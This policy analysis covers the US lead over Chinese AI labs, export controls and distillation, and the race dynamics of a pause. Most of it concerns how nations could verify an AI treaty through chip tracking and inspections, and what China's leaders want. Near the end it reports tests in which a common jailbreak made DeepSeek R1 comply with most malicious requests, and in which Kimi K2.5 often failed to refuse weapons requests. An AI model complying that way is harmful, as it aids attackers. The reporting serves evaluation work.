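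Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, usually a small one. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Nobody can convert these percentages into months, because when both countries' models get nearly everything right on a test, a gap of a few points can represent a long delay.

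American models still outperform Chinese ones on harder tests. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. One of the tests requires a model to build a working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

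Eight months is therefore a reasonable figure for the spring of 2026. Judging by the Bloomberg numbers, the lead may have shrunk since then. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been only four months behind the best closed ones since January. It does not separate these by country, but Chinese labs make many of the leading open-weight models. However, CAISI compared only publicly available models, and American labs may be further ahead with unreleased ones. Anthropic's target would require the lead to grow by at least half, and perhaps to triple.

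### How the lead leaks

Anthropic blames the small size of the lead on gaps in the export controls, including smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. DeepSeek has also been accused by US officials and in news reports of training its latest model on banned chips.

Renting chips abroad was easier because it was legal. Export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a company in Hangzhou could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their main models this way in South-East Asia.

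A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, presented it as a rule on remote access to "super intelligence" chips, its term for AI chips in general (BIS, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because US officials think chips could be diverted from there. Most American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

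Distillation lets a developer benefit from American compute without access to the chips. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. American companies have gotten better at blocking this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that better safeguards have helped delay GLM-5.5, the next main model from the Chinese lab Z.AI. The new chip rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

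These reports are the best evidence so far that tighter controls can widen the lead, though the effect is probably modest. If each Moonshot model still came out equally close to the frontier, doubling the interval would make the company's newest model three months older on average. The lead would grow further only if each new model was also weaker when it appeared. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is gloomier about the companies' prospects. But Z.AI has already responded by making a smaller model more capable. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

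### How much time a lead buys

If an American developer is six months ahead and stops, and its Chinese rival keeps its pace, the rival catches up after six months. Working at half speed would make the lead last a year, but the developer would make only six months' worth of progress in that year. Either way, it gains six months for safety.

Theft of a trained model would shorten the lead. The model is a large file, and anyone who copies it gets the result of the training without repeating it. A thief would catch up that day, however far behind it had been. China would still need chips to run the stolen model, so it might run fewer copies, but the American developer could no longer count on being ahead.

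Supporters of a lead would not want it to fall to zero either. The table shows how many months a pause could last if progress elsewhere stayed steady.

| Lead at the start | Pause until the rival draws level | Pause that preserves a six-month lead | Pause if a rival steals the model after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | 3 |

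A longer lead is clearly better, but it brings almost no benefit without strong security. This is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to legally require AI companies to protect their models from theft.

Progress might not stay steady. A rival that depended on distillation could slow down as it caught up, because it would have nothing newer to copy. And if AI was speeding up the leader's research, a six-month lead could mean a much bigger gap in ability than it does today. The pause would still end when the rival reached the same point and its research sped up too.

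Nobody knows how long alignment will take. When Amodei explained the idea to Schneider, he imagined spending six months of a two-year lead on safety. Spending that long would leave a year of an 18-month lead, but only two months of today's eight-month lead, and Aschenbrenner regards a two-month lead as no margin. But Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year halt might be too short. No lead under discussion is that long, and Amodei doubts that export controls could create one that long. So the strategy can work only if a year or two of extra care is enough to make powerful AI safe.

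### Would the leader slow down?

Even a long lead improves safety only if the leader uses it, and the assumption that it will is the weakest part of the argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) examines the leader's choice with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but think a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

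Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The second team's expected value from winning is then also roughly *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it stays behind. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 reduces the chance to 40 per cent. Halving the enmity instead has the same effect, so a policy that widened the lead but made the rivals more hostile might achieve little.

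The leader in this model uses its entire lead for safety, as Amodei hopes. But it has no other use for the lead, because it wins the same prize whether it finishes far ahead or only just ahead, whereas a real company can earn more money by releasing a better model sooner. The model also leaves out theft, and it assumes that teams know how much safety their efforts produce and that enough effort removes all the danger. Neither assumption is true of alignment today.

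Two of its other results are a problem for the lead-first strategy. Adding teams can increase the danger. When capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends on its distance from the second-place team, so if the top two teams are both American, a lead over China doesn't affect that choice. The danger can also rise as teams learn more about one another, because a team that sees a rival close behind may feel it has to cut corners on safety, while one that doesn't know its position has little reason to think that doing so will decide the race. AI companies publish their test scores, so they usually know when a rival is close.

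There is little sign that American labs would use a longer lead to be more cautious. In Anthropic's better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, which means nobody has used it to slow down. None of the company's three requests would require American labs to train models more slowly. The paper does say that a lead would give democracies "breathing room", but it describes this as room to set rules and norms for AI. Anthropic showed some restraint when it limited access to Mythos Preview, but that decision did not require a pause in building the next model.

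Amodei has also explained that restraint is so difficult because AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year. In January, when the US was already ahead, he wrote that its policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation. A supporter of the strategy could answer that the present lead is too short to allow a slowdown, and that companies would behave differently if they were 18 months ahead of China. But each company would still have American competitors much less than 18 months behind it.

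### Could a government force a pause?

Amodei would use export controls to hold China back and a common legal framework to govern the race between companies within democracies. If a law made every American lab stop at once, none would fall behind another by obeying. The length of the pause would then depend on the lead over China, as intended.

The outside testing that Amodei proposed in June could be part of such a law. It would cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Testers would check whether the model could carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons, whether humans could lose control of it, and whether it could automate AI research in ways that made the other dangers worse. If the risks were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Coordination within the coalition would extend similar rules to allied countries.

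This is a serious reply, because it removes the penalty for being the only careful company. But the power he describes is over the release of models. A company that couldn't sell a dangerous model might still use it internally to help build a more capable one, and humans could lose control of a model before its release. The government would also need power over training to force a pause in development. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary if AI begins to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, but he thinks it is too early to write them.

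Timing is also a problem. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in that time. Officials would then have to order American labs to stop while Chinese labs continued. An 18-month lead would make that decision easier than a two-month one, but officials who shared Amodei's fear of the Chinese government might still refuse. If the lead is meant to allow a pause, it would make sense to decide in advance which test results would trigger one, how long it would last and who could end it, but *2028* proposes no such rule.

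## Could each country detect cheating by the other?

The United States and China would have little trust in each other, so each government would want its own evidence that the other was keeping to the agreed limits. Under an agreement like MIRI's, each government would need to know where the other country's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and what its researchers are working on.

Chips are the easiest thing to monitor because they are physical objects that come from a few factories. Telling what a chip is doing is harder, since permitted and forbidden work use the same basic arithmetic. Research is harder still to monitor, because an idea has no physical location to inspect and a researcher may need only a handful of chips to test it.

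### The main methods

Two reports cover most of the possible methods for detecting cheating. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), written for MIRI, estimates how soon each method could be ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself. Three layers are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Both reports assume the cheater is a determined government, and Scher and Thiergart imagine one that spends billions of dollars on evasion.

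In the table, the development times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates. They run from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and inspections | Declared chips that go missing | Chips that nobody declared | Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Under 1 year |
| Supply-chain tracking | New chips that disappear before installation | Chips sold before tracking began | Inspectors in chip factories | Possible with existing methods |
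| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | Older chips, or chips with stolen keys | Little | 2–4 years |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised ones | None | In use |
| Power records | Large, constant electricity use | Small sites, and what the power is for | Utility companies' records | Records exist |
| Limits on data flow between chips | Large training runs | Training that needs little communication | Network equipment, but no code | Under 1 year |
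| Secure devices beside chips | Forbidden work on known chips | Chips without the device | Temporary access to the hardware | 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples of work | False reports about known chips | Work on hidden chips | Code, data and models, in a secure facility | 1–5 years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | A small, loyal team | Contact with staff | Available now |
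| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | A well-guarded project | No consent needed | Available now |

### Finding the chips

The simplest approach, a chip register backed by inspections as in MIRI's draft, needs no new technology. Inspectors would check the identifying numbers on a random sample of chips and use cameras to make sure that no chips left the building. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar monitoring under nuclear treaties. The obstacle is political, because the inspectors would work inside buildings that hold some of each country's most valuable secrets.

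New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of these chips. Three companies supply the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They don't believe anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Tracking every new chip would also require China to admit inspectors to its own factories.

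But millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, and it attributed 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the 4.5 million but leave about a million unaccounted for. Even one per cent of those would be 10,000 chips, enough for a serious project. Chips smuggled to Chinese companies are a particular problem, because declaring them would mean admitting to the smuggling.

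Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its answers would show roughly where it was. It would sign each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted that key could make a different chip answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to prevent this.

### Finding a hidden data centre

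A government that couldn't account for every chip would have to search for buildings that might contain the missing ones. Satellites can do this without the other country's permission, and they work well for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s use. A site of that size needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit into an ordinary-looking 12-metre container.

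The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make it harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a disguised site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

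Electricity records have a similar weakness. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas AI chips use a lot day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so the records can only produce a list of possible AI sites. That list grows quickly when it includes smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. A foreign government would also need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

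### How small a site would matter?

Whether these gaps are serious depends on what someone could do with a site small enough to hide. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would take one chip about 79 years. A hundred chips working together would need 289 days, and 1,000 would need 29.

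| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times may be too long. MIRI's own estimates imply that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which would make every run in the table two and a half times as fast.

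A site with 1,000 chips could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling within a month, and it would probably not be recognisable in satellite images. Even a container of 100 chips could exceed the ceiling in less than a year. Inspectors could not rely on finding such sites, so to prevent every run above 10²⁴ FLOP they would have to account for nearly all the world's AI chips.

But a run of that size would use only a third of the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3. With the methods of 2025, it would break the agreement without producing a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far more worrying. It would take 10,000 chips most of a year, and satellites become useful for detecting sites of roughly that size. Verification is therefore much better at ruling out a secret run on the scale of a large commercial model than at enforcing the limit MIRI wants.

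Koopmanschap and Barten note that two other proposals set their limits at 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a limit would be much easier to check, since 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach it. But it would also permit much more powerful models, so negotiators would have to choose between a limit they could enforce and one that left a wide margin for safety.

If researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute, a hidden site could train a model that had previously needed a site ten times as large. A country that cheated might also divide a training run among several small sites. Chips in different places normally communicate too slowly for this to work well, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart consider such progress a reason to monitor even fairly small data centres.

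### Checking what known chips are doing

Most of each country's chips would sit in declared data centres, where inspectors could count them but would also need to know how the operator was using them. Switching the chips off would remove that need, and inspectors could easily confirm that they were off. But a shutdown would also end all permitted uses of AI, so most of the research is about ways to check how the chips are used while they keep running.

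One promising method is for inspectors to divide a data centre into small groups of chips and restrict the data that passes between them. This would hinder large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. People could still use finished models, because a small group of chips can answer each request by itself. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

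In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this on two linked computers with four Nvidia chips in total. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the computers. Answering text requests averaged about ten kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second would have allowed text and image generation but made the training runs impractically slow. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded that limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

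Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried a training method designed to reduce communication. It cut the data sent from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they judge that the limit still held. This is encouraging for such a cheap method, though the test used only four chips, while a data centre might have 100,000. The test also relied on measurements from the operator's own computers, which a dishonest operator might falsify. A training method that needed even less communication could defeat the limit.

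Inspectors who wanted more detail could ask the operator to keep a record of everything its chips did. They would choose parts of the record at random and repeat the work on separate computers to see whether the results matched. If they did, and the permitted work in the record used nearly all of the chips' capacity, too little would be left for a forbidden training run.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, show that catching false records might take few checks. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a thousandth of the capacity is 100 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 289 days. Random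 checks could thus expose a diversion this small, provided that false records reliably fail the check.

Detection is difficult to guarantee. Repeating the same AI computation can give slightly different results, so inspectors must allow some mismatch, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to work out whether the extra operations were innocent.

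Re-running work is also very intrusive because it requires the operator's code, data and models, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Both countries would have to trust the facility that did the checking to reveal only whether the records were accurate.

### Devices that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to protect these secrets. A device on the data centre's outside connections would compute short digital fingerprints of all the traffic, from which nobody could reconstruct the original data. The inspectors would keep the fingerprints while the data stayed with the operator. If the inspectors later asked for part of the data and the operator altered it, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the device sent to the inspectors, so neither country would have to trust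 a processor made by the other.

Cankaya and colleagues had designed this device but not built it, and estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototypes of simpler network taps. Cankaya and colleagues' device would stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of forbidden work, but it would not directly reveal work whose results stayed inside the data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that engineers could also install taps within the data centre. Taps would not help with a data centre the inspectors did not know about.

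Security features inside the chips could show more because they would record the work directly, but Baker and colleagues think existing versions are too easy to defeat. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had passed a demanding certification. Fixing such a flaw might require replacing the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for four million H100s. Beijing would also have to trust the security features in American chips, and Washington would have to trust those in Huawei's.

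A separate security processor could sit beside each AI chip in a box that destroyed the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Both governments would still have to check that nobody had hidden a weakness in the processor or the box.

Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system that combines network taps, random checks and guards at each site. The aim is for governments to be able to install it in weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than a tenth of the price of the AI hardware. Cankaya presents it as a draft and asks security experts to find its mistakes. It will need their scrutiny, because a government with enough money could build a copy and practise defeating it in private.

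### Finding secret research

Even if countries fully controlled large training runs, researchers could still look for better methods in secret. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would let people keep 16 H100s without declaring them, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

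However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so researchers must eventually test the promising ones at a larger scale. If they did this in a declared data centre, inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar methods. A team that stayed on hidden chips would avoid this check but have much less compute.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or discourage forbidden research. Inspectors could work full-time at known AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Software could screen the companies' code and record what employees did on their work computers. These would be among the most intrusive measures in any agreement, and Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression.

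Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. Frontier AI still takes many people to build. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits more than 1,200. Anyone on a project that size might report a breach or give it away in an interview. Baker and colleagues add that these people could also reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, such as a secret change to a chip's design.

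Governments could make it easier for insiders to report cheating. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An engineer on a secret military project in China would still take an enormous risk by speaking up. Baker and colleagues recommend regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, but the suspected government would have to cooperate.

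Intelligence agencies could look for cheating without that cooperation by intercepting messages, recruiting informants and tracking chip purchases. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But a government may be reluctant to show the other side how it obtained its evidence. Intelligence agencies also make mistakes, and Cankaya cites the false conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

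Detection methods that depend on people will become less effective as AI does more of the research. A secret project might then need a few managers and technicians instead of hundreds of engineers. Scher points out that most AI research today needs both human experts and compute, but that eventually compute alone could be enough. Finding the chips would then matter even more. An agreement signed before that point would be easier to verify than one signed after it.

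### The case for optimism

AI inspectors could begin with a few chip factories, whereas nuclear inspectors have to track uranium from many mines. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. A secret project would have to evade satellites, informants and inspectors at the same time, and Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors because they need to catch a cheat only once.

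Inspectors may also be able to check compliance without seeing secrets. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed test on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. The United States and China could use them to check each other's compliance without revealing their models. Where the technology is not ready, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with more access could often do these checks instead. They concluded that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if both governments were determined to.

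### The case for pessimism

Almost everything a country would need to cheat also has a legitimate use. The same chips and engineers can train a forbidden model or help forecast the weather. Millions of chips are already spread around the world, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold AI at a fixed level forever. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against AI that will later become easy to build.

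Much of the technology for detecting cheating is also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that nobody has yet developed to the standard a government would need, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Baker and colleagues think a capable government could evade the technical layers of verification until research on them has advanced considerably.

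Few people are doing that research. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the main type of secure device, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips the device would monitor. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field lacks money and talent, and that mainland China has essentially no community working on treaty verification. The lack of Chinese researchers matters because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust equipment that only Westerners have designed and tested.

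The optimists have the better case on large data centres. With inspectors, cameras and existing satellites, each country could probably detect a frontier training run at a known site, and would have a good chance of finding a secret site with tens of thousands of chips. The pessimists are right about smaller sites and research. Neither country could currently be confident that the other had no hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. Anthropic is therefore right to warn that training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos, but this applies much more to small runs than to the enormous ones that produce today's best models.

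### Detecting a breach in time

Finding a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. When American officials assessed the START nuclear treaty in 1989, they asked whether the United States could collect evidence of cheating, and also whether it could judge how serious the cheating was and respond before it mattered.

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same idea to a pause in AI development. In its example, the leading country is six months ahead when both countries stop. If the other country secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original lead because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

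The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries obey the agreement at first. Gan assumes that they keep doubling their compute every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. One that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be in time if it started at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it started a year in.

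Suppose instead that inspectors are equally likely to discover the programme in any month and take six months on average. Suppose also that the other government needs three months to restart its own work. Gan's catch-up times then give these chances:

| When the cheating starts | Time to catch up | Chance of discovery before then | Chance of discovery with three months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
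| Start of the pause | 12 months | 86% | 78% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 76% | 61% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 62% | 37% |

The inspectors are equally good in every row. An inspection system that seemed adequate when the governments signed the agreement might therefore need to become much faster, or the agreement would also need to slow the growth of compute.

Gan's figures are illustrative assumptions about a country that restarts its whole national programme. A team with 1,000 hidden chips would progress far more slowly, but a rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts. The general point holds as long as compute keeps growing.

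A single training run can leave inspectors even less time. The same inspectors would have about a 15 per cent chance of discovering a site with 1,000 chips before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100 chips would take much longer, raising the chance to 79 per cent, although in practice the smaller site would also be harder to detect.

Confirming suspected cheating also takes time. A failed check might mean cheating, faulty equipment or a software error. Cankaya thinks the two governments should agree in advance on how to investigate, because a cheating country could blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and a government that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The deadlines in MIRI's draft add up to about a week, but if the suspected country used a veto, the other might have to decide what to do with only the evidence it already had.

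By that time the secret run might be over. Inspectors could still seize the chips, but they could not be sure of finding every copy of the model.

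## Does the Chinese leadership want limits on advanced AI?

Even perfect inspections would be useless unless China's leaders were willing to sign an agreement. They say publicly that AI must stay under human control, and their laws already restrict what Chinese companies may release. Neither amounts to wanting a cap on how capable AI becomes. Chinese policy puts much more effort into spreading the use of AI across the economy than into slowing its development.

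Evidence about China's intentions includes what leaders say, what scientists say, what companies do and what the state pays for. People often mix these kinds of evidence, but they need separate treatment. A Chinese scientist who signs a statement about catastrophic risk doesn't speak for the Politburo, and a company that publishes no safety tests may be ignoring its government's wishes or following them.

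### What the leaders say

Xi Jinping has said much the same thing about AI for three years. His Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He used similar words at the White House on 24 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi had gone slightly further in October 2026, calling for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

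The formula does not specify what China would give up to keep AI under control. Someone at MIRI could accept it and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to control one, while Amodei could accept it and conclude that democracies should build one first.

Xi's instructions to his own officials are probably a better guide to his priorities than his remarks to an American president. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he said AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He also told officials to make China self-reliant in AI and concentrate on applications. But state media reported the session, so he presumably expected foreigners to read about it.

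China's plans for global AI governance are largely about access to AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan covers risk assessment and safety standards, but most of its 13 points concern development, infrastructure and help for poorer countries. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

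China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have the central role, as a spokesman repeated in Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). MIRI's draft would instead begin with a two-member council in which China could veto anything. Beijing might well accept that much power, but it would have to explain the arrangement to the countries it has promised an equal say.

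The Chinese leadership would find Amodei's coalition of democracies much harder to accept. On 16 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States and nine other countries had signed. The spokeswoman answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). China's 2023 initiative contains the same objection. China would probably give the same answer to an invitation to join later on terms the democracies had already written.

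### What Chinese law restricts

China has regulated AI products more strictly than the United States has. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the public until the end of August, after regulators approved it. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

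Beijing therefore already has something like the power over releases that Amodei wants Washington to have, and it has used that power even though this did some harm to its own companies. This counts against the common claim that China would never slow its AI industry.

But the 2023 rules do not stop a company from training a model of any size and using it internally. Amodei's proposal has the same gap. The rules also reflect the Communist Party's own concerns. They require AI content to uphold "core socialist values", and the 2024 testing standard that followed lists 31 risks, most of them about what a model writes.

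Chinese officials know about the danger that future AI could escape human control. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework includes this danger, but it is guidance and does not limit training.

### What Chinese scientists say

Some of China's most respected computer scientists want far more than this. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, argues that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and to halt it if a model shows worrying abilities. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, wrote it with two other Tsinghua professors, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, and with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The proposal goes further than the red lines Yao endorsed at the dialogues in Beijing and Venice,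 because it would let a government stop a model during development.

These people have access to the leadership. Xue has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, and in June 2024 Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his work. If negotiations began, Beijing would have advisers who understood the case for a halt. It might not take their advice, since political leaders often honour scientists without listening to them.

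Other Chinese experts think a halt is unrealistic. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five analysts argue that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities. They also doubt that inspectors could detect secret training, and expect AI to advance several generations while governments negotiate. They suggest that Anthropic may be exaggerating the danger, citing Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two Western sceptics who think AI is still far from improving itself without human help.

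Their argument closely resembles the American case against an agreement, except that they expect some country to refuse, not China specifically. They don't speak for the government either. But Chinese academics cannot freely publish views that offend it, so Beijing evidently tolerates open doubt about a pause as well as open support for one.

### What Chinese companies do

Chinese labs publish little about the safety of their models. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Labs may have run tests without publishing them. The count also predates DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 and may be out of date.

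Outside tests also found weak safeguards. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards) on a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1. The model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. In April 2026 an independent assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models. Anthropic cites both results and competes with these companies, but it did not run the tests.

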